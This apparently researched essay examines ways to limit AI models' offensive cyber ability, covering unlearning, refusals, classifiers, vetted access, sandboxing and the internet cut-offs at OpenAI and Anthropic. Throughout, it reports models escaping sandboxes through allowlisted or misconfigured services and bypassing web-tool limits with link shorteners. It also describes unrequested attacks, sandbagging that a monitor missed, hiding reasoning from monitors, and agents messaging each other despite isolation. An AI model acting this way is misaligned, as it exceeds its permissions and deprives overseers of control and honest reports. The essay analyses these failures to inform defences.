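Researchers usually measure the result with WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so a model that knows nothing should score about 25%. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) reports that 1,987 of the questions are about cybersecurity.

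Suppressing cyber knowledge looks easy by this measure. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects a model's activations while it runs, without changing its parameters. The method lowered the cyber score of Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, from 43.10% to 26.47%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.90% to 58.05%. Because the parameters stay the same, the method protects a model only when the model's developer runs it.

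However, WMDP is a quiz, and a model can fail it and still be able to attack a computer. Some of its questions also aren't about attacks. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that people who read a sample of 128 cyber questions judged 20 of them harmless. One was "Which command is used to change the permissions of a file?", which programmers need to know for everyday work.

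Ideally, then, unlearning should not reduce the cyber score all the way to 25%. Suppose a perfect method left Zephyr guessing on the 108 dangerous questions in the sample and scoring its usual 43.10% on the 20 harmless ones:

(0.25 × 108 + 0.431 × 20) / 128 ≈ 27.8%

The reported 26.47% is slightly lower, which could mean that the method removed some harmless knowledge too. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. But a developer who tries to push the score as low as possible is partly training the model to forget ordinary computing.

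### How easily the skill returns

A little further training usually undoes unlearning. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports a test of NPO, an unlearning method, on the biology part of WMDP. After unlearning, the model Zephyr answered 26% of the questions correctly, about the same as guessing. Three passes through a small set of relevant examples raised its score to 51%, and increasing the set to 60 examples raised it to 63%. With an added defence, the score reached only 36%.

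A good result before retraining does not reliably predict a lasting one. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that retraining restored the most accuracy where unlearning had looked most successful beforehand. The unlearning method RMU had reduced Zephyr's accuracy on the forgotten subject to near chance, and retraining restored 28 percentage points. Another method had damaged the model so badly that its accuracy on general questions was 26%. Retraining on the forgotten subject raised that general accuracy to 55%, so part of the apparent recovery of the forgotten subject came from repairing the damaged model.

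Newer unlearning methods are harder to reverse. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compared models that had forgotten equally well and found that its added technique consistently reduced how much knowledge they regained, though it did not fully prevent recovery. Filtering lasts longer than unlearning, at least in Rathi and Radford's medical models. At the largest size, restoring the knowledge took 13 times as many tokens after strict token filtering as after RMU, and the gap widened as models grew.

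Rathi and Radford argue that an ability acquired in pretraining is extremely hard to remove. This matters most when outsiders have the model's parameters. If the parameters stay on the developer's own computers, users can't retrain them freely, and shallow unlearning may be enough. Later training by the developer could still bring the ability back by accident, so the developer would have to repeat the tests after each round.

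### What Anthropic tried with Opus 4.7

In 2026, Anthropic tried to limit the cyber skill of a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.7. The company wrote in its announcement, reposted as *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*, that during training it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", which means making the model worse at cyber tasks relative to everything else. It also described the model as less capable in this area than Claude Mythos Preview.

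The comparison with Mythos Preview doesn't show whether the experiment worked, because Mythos Preview was the stronger model in general. Opus 4.6 is a better reference point. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the model's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Opus 4.7 was more capable than Opus 4.6 overall but similar at cyber tasks. This is what we would expect to see if the reduction worked, but it could also have happened without any deliberate effort, since skills don't all improve at the same rate. Only a comparison with a version of Opus 4.7 trained without the reduction could show whether the reduction was responsible.

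The reduction, whatever its size, did not make the model harmless. Opus 4.7 used basic techniques to attack a real company during Anthropic's misconfigured tests. A developer would find it hard to remove such techniques from a model that still understands passwords, databases and servers.

### Refusals

Refusal training teaches the model when not to write code, but leaves its ability to do so intact. The developer trains the model on harmful and harmless requests, each paired with the desired response. For code, a choice between only helping and refusing is often too crude, because a legitimate request can still lead to a dangerous program.

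*PurpCode* (2025) presents a model trained to reason first about what the user is trying to achieve, then about what could go wrong with the code. In one example, a user wants a program that calls `exec`, a Python command that runs any code it receives. A legitimate tool might need `exec`, but an attacker who can feed text to the program could take over the computer.

Qwen3-235B, a larger general model, identified the risk but wrote the program without protection, partly on the grounds that the user had asked for it. PurpCode-32B did not refuse, because it found nothing wrong with the user's purpose. It also identified the danger of `exec`, put the program in a sandbox and allowed it to run only a fixed list of trusted snippets, which gave the user a working program with less risk.

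The example shows how a model can avoid both kinds of mistake, but not how often either occurs. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of harmful cyber requests written to defeat its refusal training, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These requests are much harder than what a model normally receives, and Astra's released version has other safeguards for when it fails to refuse. But a determined attacker tries more than once. If Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of failing to refuse each attempt, ten attempts would succeed at least once 59% of the time. Developers therefore also watch for patterns across conversations, and OpenAI makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky.

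### Safeguard classifiers

Safeguard classifiers can examine requests, responses or the model's activations, and can block a dangerous response even if the model doesn't refuse the request. Opus 4.7 has such classifiers, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* describes them as a trial before a wider release of models as strong as Mythos Preview.

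Safeguards can offset improvements in a model's cyber capabilities. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than the earlier Opus 4.7 on most of its cyber tests without safeguards, but that the two models performed about equally with safeguards in place.

These systems also stop legitimate work, partly because malicious requests are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 out of a million coding requests are malicious, and that a classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It stops 950 malicious requests and misses 50, but it also stops 9,990 legitimate ones, so more than nine in ten of the requests it blocks are legitimate. A stricter setting would miss fewer malicious requests but block even more legitimate ones.

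OpenAI expects such mistakes with Astra and warned users that the safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security and long tasks that seem unrelated to security. The warning doesn't include an error rate. In ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool Codex, a person may be able to review a paused action and continue, but a task that runs through the API stops.

A developer can reduce the harm from false alarms by passing flagged requests to a weaker model instead of blocking them. The 9,990 legitimate users in the example would then get an answer, though perhaps a worse one. The 950 malicious users would also get an answer, so the method is only as safe as the weaker model. If Astra's flagged requests went to GPT-5.6 Sol, an attacker would get a model that failed the Zero Energy range every time instead of the one that solved it. But Sol can still do a good deal of harm,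 so it would need its own safeguards.

### When the model itself is the problem

Refusals and classifiers mainly protect against harmful users. They help less when a user's request is innocent and the model attacks something on its own initiative, so OpenAI added a second set of safeguards to Astra. OpenAI trained the model to respect security restrictions and built a monitor that checks the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task.

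To test the training, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the benchmark involved in the Hugging Face incident, and added decoy systems that a model could attack instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Yet in AISI's simulated security tests, Astra completed unrequested supply-chain attacks far more often than Sol. Astra evidently learned to avoid the decoys without learning to stay within its limits everywhere. OpenAI later revised its system card to acknowledge that a lack of failures in such tests does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

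The monitor has weaknesses too. In another test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Astra wrote down less of its reasoning, and a monitor that read only this reasoning caught fewer of the attacks. A monitor that also read Astra's actions caught them all. In separate tests, OpenAI instructed the model to sabotage code, and even the monitor that read both missed some of the sabotage.

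### OpenAI's thresholds and the release of Astra

Vetted access acts latest of all, because the developer keeps the skill intact and decides who may use it. OpenAI ties this decision to its Preparedness Framework, a policy that sorts dangerous abilities into levels. A model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to carrying out attacks on a larger scale. It could do so by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

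- It can find unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected, critical systems and write working attacks for them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when a person gives it only a general goal.

A developer must have safeguards in place before releasing a model at the High level. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, because it could do damage inside the company.

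OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber capability in February 2026. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it confirmed that level on 1 September. Astra had broken out of a browser and had combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. Neither condition requires a model to succeed every time, and Astra failed many of Irregular's harder challenges.

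OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming the level. According to Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026), a limited set of organisations in the company's Daybreak programme received it first, and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow within days. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the released version could review code for security problems but would not create exploits. OpenAI initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers.

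Daybreak itself has two tiers, which Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* described before Astra's release.

| User | Intended access |
|---|---|
| General public | Ordinary programming and security review, with exploit creation blocked |
| Daybreak Blue | General-purpose models for defensive work, such as finding flaws, analysing malware and checking repairs |
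| Daybreak Red | Specialised models that refuse less and can develop exploits to test a system |

The public and a vetted tester can therefore get very different results from the same underlying model. OpenAI's published cyber scores for Astra were obtained with Daybreak Blue access, so an ordinary customer could not reproduce them.

### The same skill for repair and attack

In November 2026 OpenAI introduced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model trained to find flaws and develop fixes, and offered it first to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers. One of its first jobs was to search for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on much of the world's computing equipment. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), CyberScoop reported that the model developed exploits for 948 flaws, while TechCrunch reported that the company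 prepared patches for 948 potential issues.

The accounts are compatible, because a defender often needs an exploit. An exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real, and if it stops working after the flaw is patched, the maintainers know that the patch blocks at least that attack. An attacker would do the same work up to the point where the flaw is reported. The search cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per flaw, and would have cost the same for someone who meant to keep the flaws secret.

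A classifier given only the code can't distinguish the two. Vetting adds information about the user, such as an employer, a stated purpose and past behaviour. That information helps, but vetted users can lie, and criminals can steal their accounts. OpenAI responded with stricter identity and account security for GPT-6 Cyber, extra monitoring, and more frequent checks when a request involves high-risk behaviour.

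Vetting also leaves out people with good reasons to use the skill. OpenAI says Daybreak includes thousands of security professionals, but a volunteer who maintains a small open-source library may never apply. Some security researchers complain that even the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

Rathi and Radford suggest combining vetting with filtering. A developer could give the public a model trained without the dangerous material and give trusted users a complete one. It would not have to train the second model from scratch, because it could restore the missing material later with fairly little further training. The public version would then reveal little if its safeguards failed. This works better for a separate body of knowledge than for the ability to find flaws, which the public version would need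 to fix the programs it writes.

### A ban on coding or a limit on attacks

Few developers would consider building a model that can't program at all, so most of these measures aim to limit only offensive cyber skill. Limiting all coding ability would protect against different dangers than limiting offensive cyber skill would.

| Danger | Ban on all coding | Limit on offensive cyber skill |
|---|---|---|
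| Attacks through unknown flaws | Large reduction | Large reduction if the limit holds |
| Break-ins through weak passwords | Some reduction | Some reduction, mainly through refusals |
| Copying itself to other machines | Break-in and installation both become harder | Break-in becomes harder, but not renting or installing |
| Faster AI research | Large reduction | Almost none |

The narrower limit does almost nothing to address fears of recursive self-improvement, such as Tegmark's, because an AI can design its successor without attacking anything. For someone mainly worried about break-ins, a total ban blocks all the model's useful programming to prevent the small part that could help an attacker. The narrower limit blocks much less useful work, but most of what it blocks is the work of people who defend computer systems.

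A ban is also easier to verify. A developer can give a model a few hundred programming problems and see whether any of its programs work. The developer can't similarly test whether a model has lost the ability to find flaws for attackers but kept it for defenders, because both uses require the same ability. The developer can only measure how often the model agrees to find flaws for attackers.

Either test could mislead if a model hid what it could do. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on WMDP, its score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberately wrong answers. This isn't evidence that Astra would do the same without being told to, but a low score alone can't prove that unlearning or refusal training has removed a skill. With filtering, the developer can also inspect the training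 data to check what the model never had a chance to learn.

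## Limiting the connection to the internet

A developer can limit what a model's programs reach without reducing its programming skill. There are several degrees of connection between a sealed sandbox and the open internet. The online shop's agent, for example, might need some access to get a library for testing its repair to the ratings function.

| Connection | How the agent gets the library | What the shop loses | What can still go wrong |
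|---|---|---|---|
| None | Someone puts it in the sandbox beforehand | Any library that nobody foresaw | The agent finds a flaw in the sandbox |
| Stored copies of web pages and packages | From the stored collection | New releases and recent security fixes | The collection already contains a malicious package |
| Reading only | From any public site | Anything that requires logging in, posting or ordering | A malicious package gets in, or private data leaks out |
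| An allowlist | From the one listed registry | Help from every other site | The registry has a flaw or hosts a malicious package |
| Approval for each request | From any site, once the owner agrees | The owner's time | The owner agrees without reading |
| Open access | From any site | Nothing | Any of the above, on any site |

A developer can combine these. An agent might read stored pages freely, download libraries from an allowlist and ask a person about everything else.

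Working with no connection takes more effort than the table suggests, because most libraries depend on other libraries, which have dependencies of their own. Whoever prepares the sandbox has to collect compatible versions of all of them. If the agent discovers partway through a task that it needs another library, it has to stop and wait for someone to add it.

Stored copies avoid most of that trouble but go out of date. If the shop refreshes its collection once a week, a security fix can arrive up to a week late. The delay also gives some protection, since new malicious packages often disappear quickly. Mythos 5's package was on PyPI for about an hour, so a copy made at a random moment each week would have had about a 1 in 168 chance of including it.

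Read-only access is less safe than it sounds. A rule against sending data doesn't stop an agent from installing a malicious package, because installing a library is a form of reading. Reading can also leak information, because each request includes the address the agent wants, and that address can contain a customer's name. On some websites, opening a link can trigger an action, such as cancelling a booking. Blocking forms would have stopped the false police tip, but it can't guarantee that an agent won't change or reveal anything.

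### What coding products allow

OpenAI and Anthropic chose different defaults for their coding agents. In OpenAI's 2025 cloud version of Codex, a set-up script could use the internet to install libraries, but the agent itself had no access by default. Users could turn access on, limit it to a list of approved sites, and allow only requests that fetch information. When run on a user's own computer, Claude Code instead asked for approval before using a tool that contacts the network. Anthropic later added an optional sandbox that routes the agent's traffic through a proxy, which allows connections only to approved sites. Either company can change its defaults in an update.

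ChatGPT's sandbox, which OpenAI calls a container, falls between a sealed environment and an allowlist. Willison (2026), in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment*, described experiments in which the container blocked all general internet traffic from the model's programs. The usual installers for Python and JavaScript libraries still worked because they fetched packages through curated internal services. A separate tool could download files from some public addresses. OpenAI's 2023 code interpreter had given the model's programs no internet access, so the company had loosened its rule enough to make ordinary programming easier.

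### Permitted services as ways out

Every service on an allowlist is a program outside the sandbox that responds to requests from inside. If it has a flaw, an agent may be able to make it do something its operators never intended, such as contact sites that are not on the list. OpenAI's agents got online this way in July by exploiting a package service that, as GitLab (2026) points out, was on their sandbox's allowlist. The same danger exists wherever untrusted code runs behind an allowlist, including in the systems many companies use to test their programs automatically.

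The risk grows with the length of the list. If each of n services has an independent probability p of containing a flaw that the agent can find and use, then:

P(at least one way out) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose, as an illustration, that each service on an allowlist independently has a 2% chance of giving the agent a way out. Five services then give about a 10% chance of a way out, and twenty give about a 33% chance. A more skilled agent raises the chance for every service, so an allowlist that was adequate for last year's model may be too long for this year's.

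Repairing a service fixes only the flaws its operators know about. OpenAI reports that its security team began investigating the package service on 5 July, blocked a known way of gaining extra privileges, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the service. Tests resumed with those repairs in place, and the agents got out again.

Even a service without flaws can give an agent too much access. If an allowlist names only a code-hosting site, an agent that needs to download a library there can also publish code and write to strangers. Anthropic found that some of its models had used link-shortening services to get around the limits of their web tools, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. A safer arrangement is a package service that holds only approved libraries and has no internet connection of its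 own, though this has the drawbacks of using stored copies.

### Why people stop reading approval requests

A person who is asked to approve each request can judge cases that no list covers. NVIDIA calls this manual approval the most common way to manage the risk, but warns that users get so used to the requests that they approve risky ones without reviewing them.

This habit is easy to understand. Suppose the shop's agent makes 200 requests a day, and one request in 10,000 is harmful. At 20 seconds each, reading them carefully takes the owner 67 minutes a day. The owner would have to read for about 56 hours to find one harmful request, and would see only harmless ones until then, which would make the reading seem unnecessary.

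NVIDIA therefore recommends making approval requests rare. A narrow allowlist permits routine traffic, the sandbox blocks everything else by default, and a person decides the unusual cases. If the list covered 95% of the shop's requests, the owner would have ten left to read, which would take just over three minutes. If the harmful requests all went to unlisted sites, one in 500 of the requests the owner reads would be harmful, which gives the owner slightly more reason to pay attention. The benefit disappears if the harmful request goes to a site on the list, because the owner never sees it.

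NVIDIA also rejects the common shortcut of approving an action once and letting the agent repeat it. A connection that is safe when the agent downloads a library may be unsafe ten minutes later, after the agent has read a customer list.

Even careful approval of individual requests can miss a harmful plan. In July 2026, OpenAI wrote that many safety controls examine individual actions, and that this is no longer enough for agents that work alone for hours, days or weeks. Copying a file, compressing it and sending it to a backup site can each look routine. Someone who sees only the request to send the file may not know that it contains every customer's address.

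### OpenAI's first pause

The largest real tests of disconnection took place inside the companies that build the models. After the breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped using its frontier models in research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company restored a more limited form of code execution fairly quickly, then examined each kind of work separately to decide whether it could resume.

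OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held off on its largest planned training run while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. Emily Forlini, a reporter at Fortune, called this the first time the company had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Research and work on customer products otherwise continued.

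Under the new rules, model-written programs had to run in stronger sandboxes, as did any software that a model's output could compromise. OpenAI also rearranged its networks so that breaking into one workload or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet. An agent that has to defeat two independent barriers, each with a 1% chance of failing, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting out, but barriers are rarely independent in practice because one wrong setting can weaken both.

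Astra and OpenAI's specialised cyber models had to meet the strictest requirements. On 18 August a significant amount of their work was still on hold, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment research to the new environments first. This order makes sense, because a long delay to that research would also delay the evidence needed to justify a less restrictive policy.

### The September pause and the offline web

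By September, OpenAI had removed live internet access from the training of its frontier models. They trained instead in what the company calls an "offline world", a stored version of the web where they could search, browse and use applications.

On 20 September, an OpenAI model got around its internet restrictions while trying to identify the author of a blog post from a set of clues. When its search tool returned nothing useful, it tried and failed to reach public search engines, then found a misconfigured network service that forwarded its questions to an outside chatbot. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate soon afterwards. However, the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours before someone stopped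 it by hand.

The monitoring worked in September, but staff responded much more slowly than they were supposed to. Under the policy OpenAI had published a month earlier, they were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm was false. A program with an ordinary internet connection could have done a great deal during the delay, but this agent had only a limited one and used it to look for an answer.

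OpenAI paused frontier training again. This time it also stopped internal use of its most capable models with tools, broadly defined, so the pause extended well beyond reinforcement learning. It blocked the route in two separate layers and decided not to resume training that particular model. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that other frontier training and internal use resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

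During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack isolated copies of its research systems. It gave them source code and configuration details, making the defences harder to maintain than against an agent that has to discover everything itself. According to The Tribune, the agents discovered unknown flaws and misconfigured services, which they used to break out of their sandboxes, move between systems and go online. Agents that OpenAI had tried to isolate from one another also exchanged messages.

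OpenAI concluded that the agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that take effort to exploit, or routes that agents could use before anyone reacts to an alarm. The September run shows why an escape matters even when monitors detect it.

Outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research also reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

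The new system is also less isolated than "without internet access" suggests. Diario TI notes that it keeps some outside network connections, which staff need to run and monitor experiments. The agents cannot use those connections as long as the barriers hold. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed that frontier training still runs without live internet access, but said the company should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

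### Anthropic's cut-off

Anthropic had already slowed some of its work before its own cut-off in October. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved staff to security work, and that each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its usual job.

On 9 October, Anthropic extended its restrictions on live internet access to all its internal evaluations. It dropped some public tests and moved others offline. OpenAI's rule covers training and most evaluations, so the two companies reached similar policies within a few weeks, although OpenAI started with training and Anthropic with testing.

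Anthropic also changed its web tools to detect and block unsafe behaviour. In a test on the cases the company had just disclosed, the new tools blocked every one. This test was necessary but fairly easy, because the developers already knew what those cases looked like. Besides limiting the connection, the company is repairing or removing training tasks that reward a model for getting round the limits of its tools, a possible cause of the behaviour.

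Neither company has given a date for restoring access. Anthropic will wait until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, and it does not appear to have announced a return to live internet access. OpenAI will wait until its safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company did not explain what improvements that would take. Without a measurable condition, outsiders can't tell whether a company later restores access because its safeguards have improved or because of commercial pressure.

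### What isolation and monitoring cost

OpenAI acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the August changes. The only figure it has published is for monitoring. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to other AI systems, which read the model's reasoning and actions in more detail. OpenAI estimates that this takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored, though the proportion varies a great deal between kinds of work.

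OpenAI's 20% figure applies to the inference it monitors, not to all of its computing. If a laboratory has 10,000 chips and uses 6,000 of them for monitored inference, monitoring would take another 1,200 chips, or 12% of the laboratory's total. A spokesperson described the extra computing as a cost of internal research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

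A developer that leaves its agents online needs to monitor them at least as much as one that disconnects them, so monitoring shouldn't be counted as a cost of disconnection. Experts told Fortune that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the July breach probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. An organisation that prevents such a breach avoids that expense and the damage to others.

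Full disconnection would be far more disruptive than what OpenAI has done. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in Fortune that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in effect require research teams to move into them, in places such as Iowa. He doubted the safety benefit would justify this burden for a company acting alone. An OpenAI security engineer made a related complaint on X in September, after readers kept telling him to unplug the models. According to InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology site, he explained that training uses many different tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments.

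OpenAI's October policy partly answers both objections. It removed the agents' internet access but still let researchers work from elsewhere, so some outside connections remain. The engineer's point about complexity still applies to those connections. One researcher changing a setting for a good reason can open a route for thousands of agents, and the September escape began with a misconfiguration.

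### Learning the web from copies

People who build web agents also object to offline training because an agent that will book trains and fill in forms for customers has to learn how real websites behave. Real websites change constantly, reject unusual input and sometimes fail halfway through a purchase, and a model trained only on stored pages might handle this badly.

OpenAI replies that the live internet is unnecessary for training and for most evaluations. A model can learn to search, follow links and compare sources using stored pages. To learn how to place an order, it needs a simulated shop that accepts the order and updates its stock. In some ways a simulated shop is better for training than a real one, because the developer can reset it after every attempt, run thousands of attempts without disturbing anyone and check exactly what the agent bought.

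Good simulations take work to build, and gaps in them can cause new problems. The September agent began looking for a way out when its search tool returned nothing useful. If developers don't check that each task can be solved with the material in the collection, they may create more of the seemingly impossible tasks that preceded many of the year's incidents.

Simulated training might also affect how a model treats the real web. Mythos 5 reasoned its way to the false conclusion that a real package registry was part of an exercise. A model trained only on copies of websites would have more reason to make that mistake, and it would never have learned from an error that harmed a real person. A developer could penalise harmful actions in the simulation as if they were real, but the model might not show the same restraint on live sites. OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published a comparison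 of otherwise similar models trained with and without live access, so how much skill a model loses without it is also unknown.

### After release

These restrictions apply to the developers' own training and tests. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which announced the offline policy on 23 October, distinguishes research from customers' use of its released models. Models in research may not have finished their safety training, and researchers deliberately put them in difficult situations, so stricter limits make sense there.

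Once a model is on sale, its customers decide what to connect it to. OpenAI acknowledges in its November account that isolation becomes less important as models gain wider access, and that it then relies more on the model's alignment and on other controls. A model may therefore use the live web extensively only after training, when it is working for people with real accounts and data. Customers' agents also encounter text that strangers have planted to hijack them. A developer's stored collection contains such text only if someone adds it.

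A large company can limit what its staff let an AI agent access. NVIDIA recommends a list of blocked destinations that individual employees cannot override. The owner of a small online shop has no security department to maintain such a list, and can switch to open access as soon as they tire of the agent's requests for permission.

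## What AI-written code is worth, and whether a restriction would hold

A developer that refuses to teach its models to code gives up a product that customers pay for and software makers use to fix their own programs. The size of the loss depends on how it is measured. AI has multiplied the amount of code people write, but it has increased the amount of finished software much less. It also finds security flaws far faster than people fix them.

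### More code than finished software

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. He measured output by the number of pull requests, which are bundles of changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to check and merge into the shared program. The average active developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

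AI did not cause all of that increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then used colleagues' output in the same months to remove changes that affected everyone. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero, although these methods probably understate a benefit that grows with practice. The gain was 44% in collections of code started since 2022 but only about 12% in older ones, a gain that could be due to chance. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so the researchers regard their results as an upper bound for the industry.

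By April 2026 the company was spending $856 per developer per month on Claude Code, up from $42 the previous July. If AI multiplied output by 1.46, about 14 of each developer's 44 monthly pull requests were extra, and each of those cost roughly $61. An engineer's time costs far more, but the $61 doesn't include the time colleagues spent checking the extra work.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied later stages of turning code into a product. They compared more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with similar developers from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of adopting three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

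| What they counted | Output after adopting AI, as a multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues think human work causes most of this decline. Somebody still has to review the changes and decide what to launch, and extra code is a poor substitute for that. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if it can't replace it at all. The researchers estimated 0.25. If code and human effort are equally important at some stage, and both start at 1, an elasticity of 0.25 gives:

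output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Output rises by 24% with 2.8 times as much code and the same human effort, and by 26% with unlimited code. The equal weights are only an illustration, but they show why a model that writes still more code might add very little until it can also do some of the reviewing and deciding.

More software doesn't mean people use more of it, either. Demirer and colleagues tracked four app marketplaces and found more new apps in most of them since mid-2025, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. Many of these apps may be poor, or good ones may need more time to attract users, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The researchers also could not observe software that companies write for their own use, which might account for much of the benefit.

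### Fewer people reading the code

Some of the extra output came from checking the code less. At He's company, pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the work, and their coverage rose from about 19% to 84%.

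Two crude measures showed no sharp drop in code quality. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Both measures would miss a security flaw that nobody has noticed yet.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar trend in a much larger dataset, with 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI use. The human review rate for pull requests with such signs was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may explain it. Among the heaviest automators ("fleet operators" in the paper), the human review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to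 below 30%.

A restriction could let a model write code but require a person to decide whether to run it. The decline in reviewing weakens the case for this, because a company that reads every line gives up part of the gain in speed. The figures from He et al. come from a company that wanted its staff to work faster, and staff mostly coped by approving changes without comment.

### Science and people who cannot program

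App downloads are also a poor measure of the value of programs written for a single purpose, which are common in science. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program, runs each version, scores it and builds on the best. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method mathematicians had derived from a 1969 algorithm. It also improved how Google assigns jobs to its data centres. AlphaEvolve depends on code execution because it has to run thousands of programs to identify which ones work. It doesn't inherently need the open internet, because the scoring program can run on the same machines.

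People who can't program may gain the most from AI that can, but there is less evidence about them. At He's company, output rose most among managers, by about 86%, compared with 27% for junior engineers. He and colleagues think AI is letting managers who had written little code contribute more. Demirer and colleagues also found larger effects among less active developers, though neither these developers nor the managers were complete beginners.

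The owner of the online shop could now describe a program that compares suppliers' prices and have a working version the same afternoon. The program would never appear in an app marketplace, so Demirer's figures wouldn't include its value. Unlike a company's programmers, who could review the code but might not, the owner would have no way to tell whether it had the flaw that lets one customer read another's address.

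### Flaws found and flaws repaired

AI could make software safer by finding its flaws before attackers do. In August 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a contest for systems that find and repair flaws automatically. The finalists found 54 of the 70 flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

Anthropic began a much larger effort, Project Glasswing, in April 2026, when it gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders instead of releasing it to the public. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software within weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had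 found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also used its models to search open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. The table compares figures for May and November. The May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

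| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws repaired | 6% | 12% |
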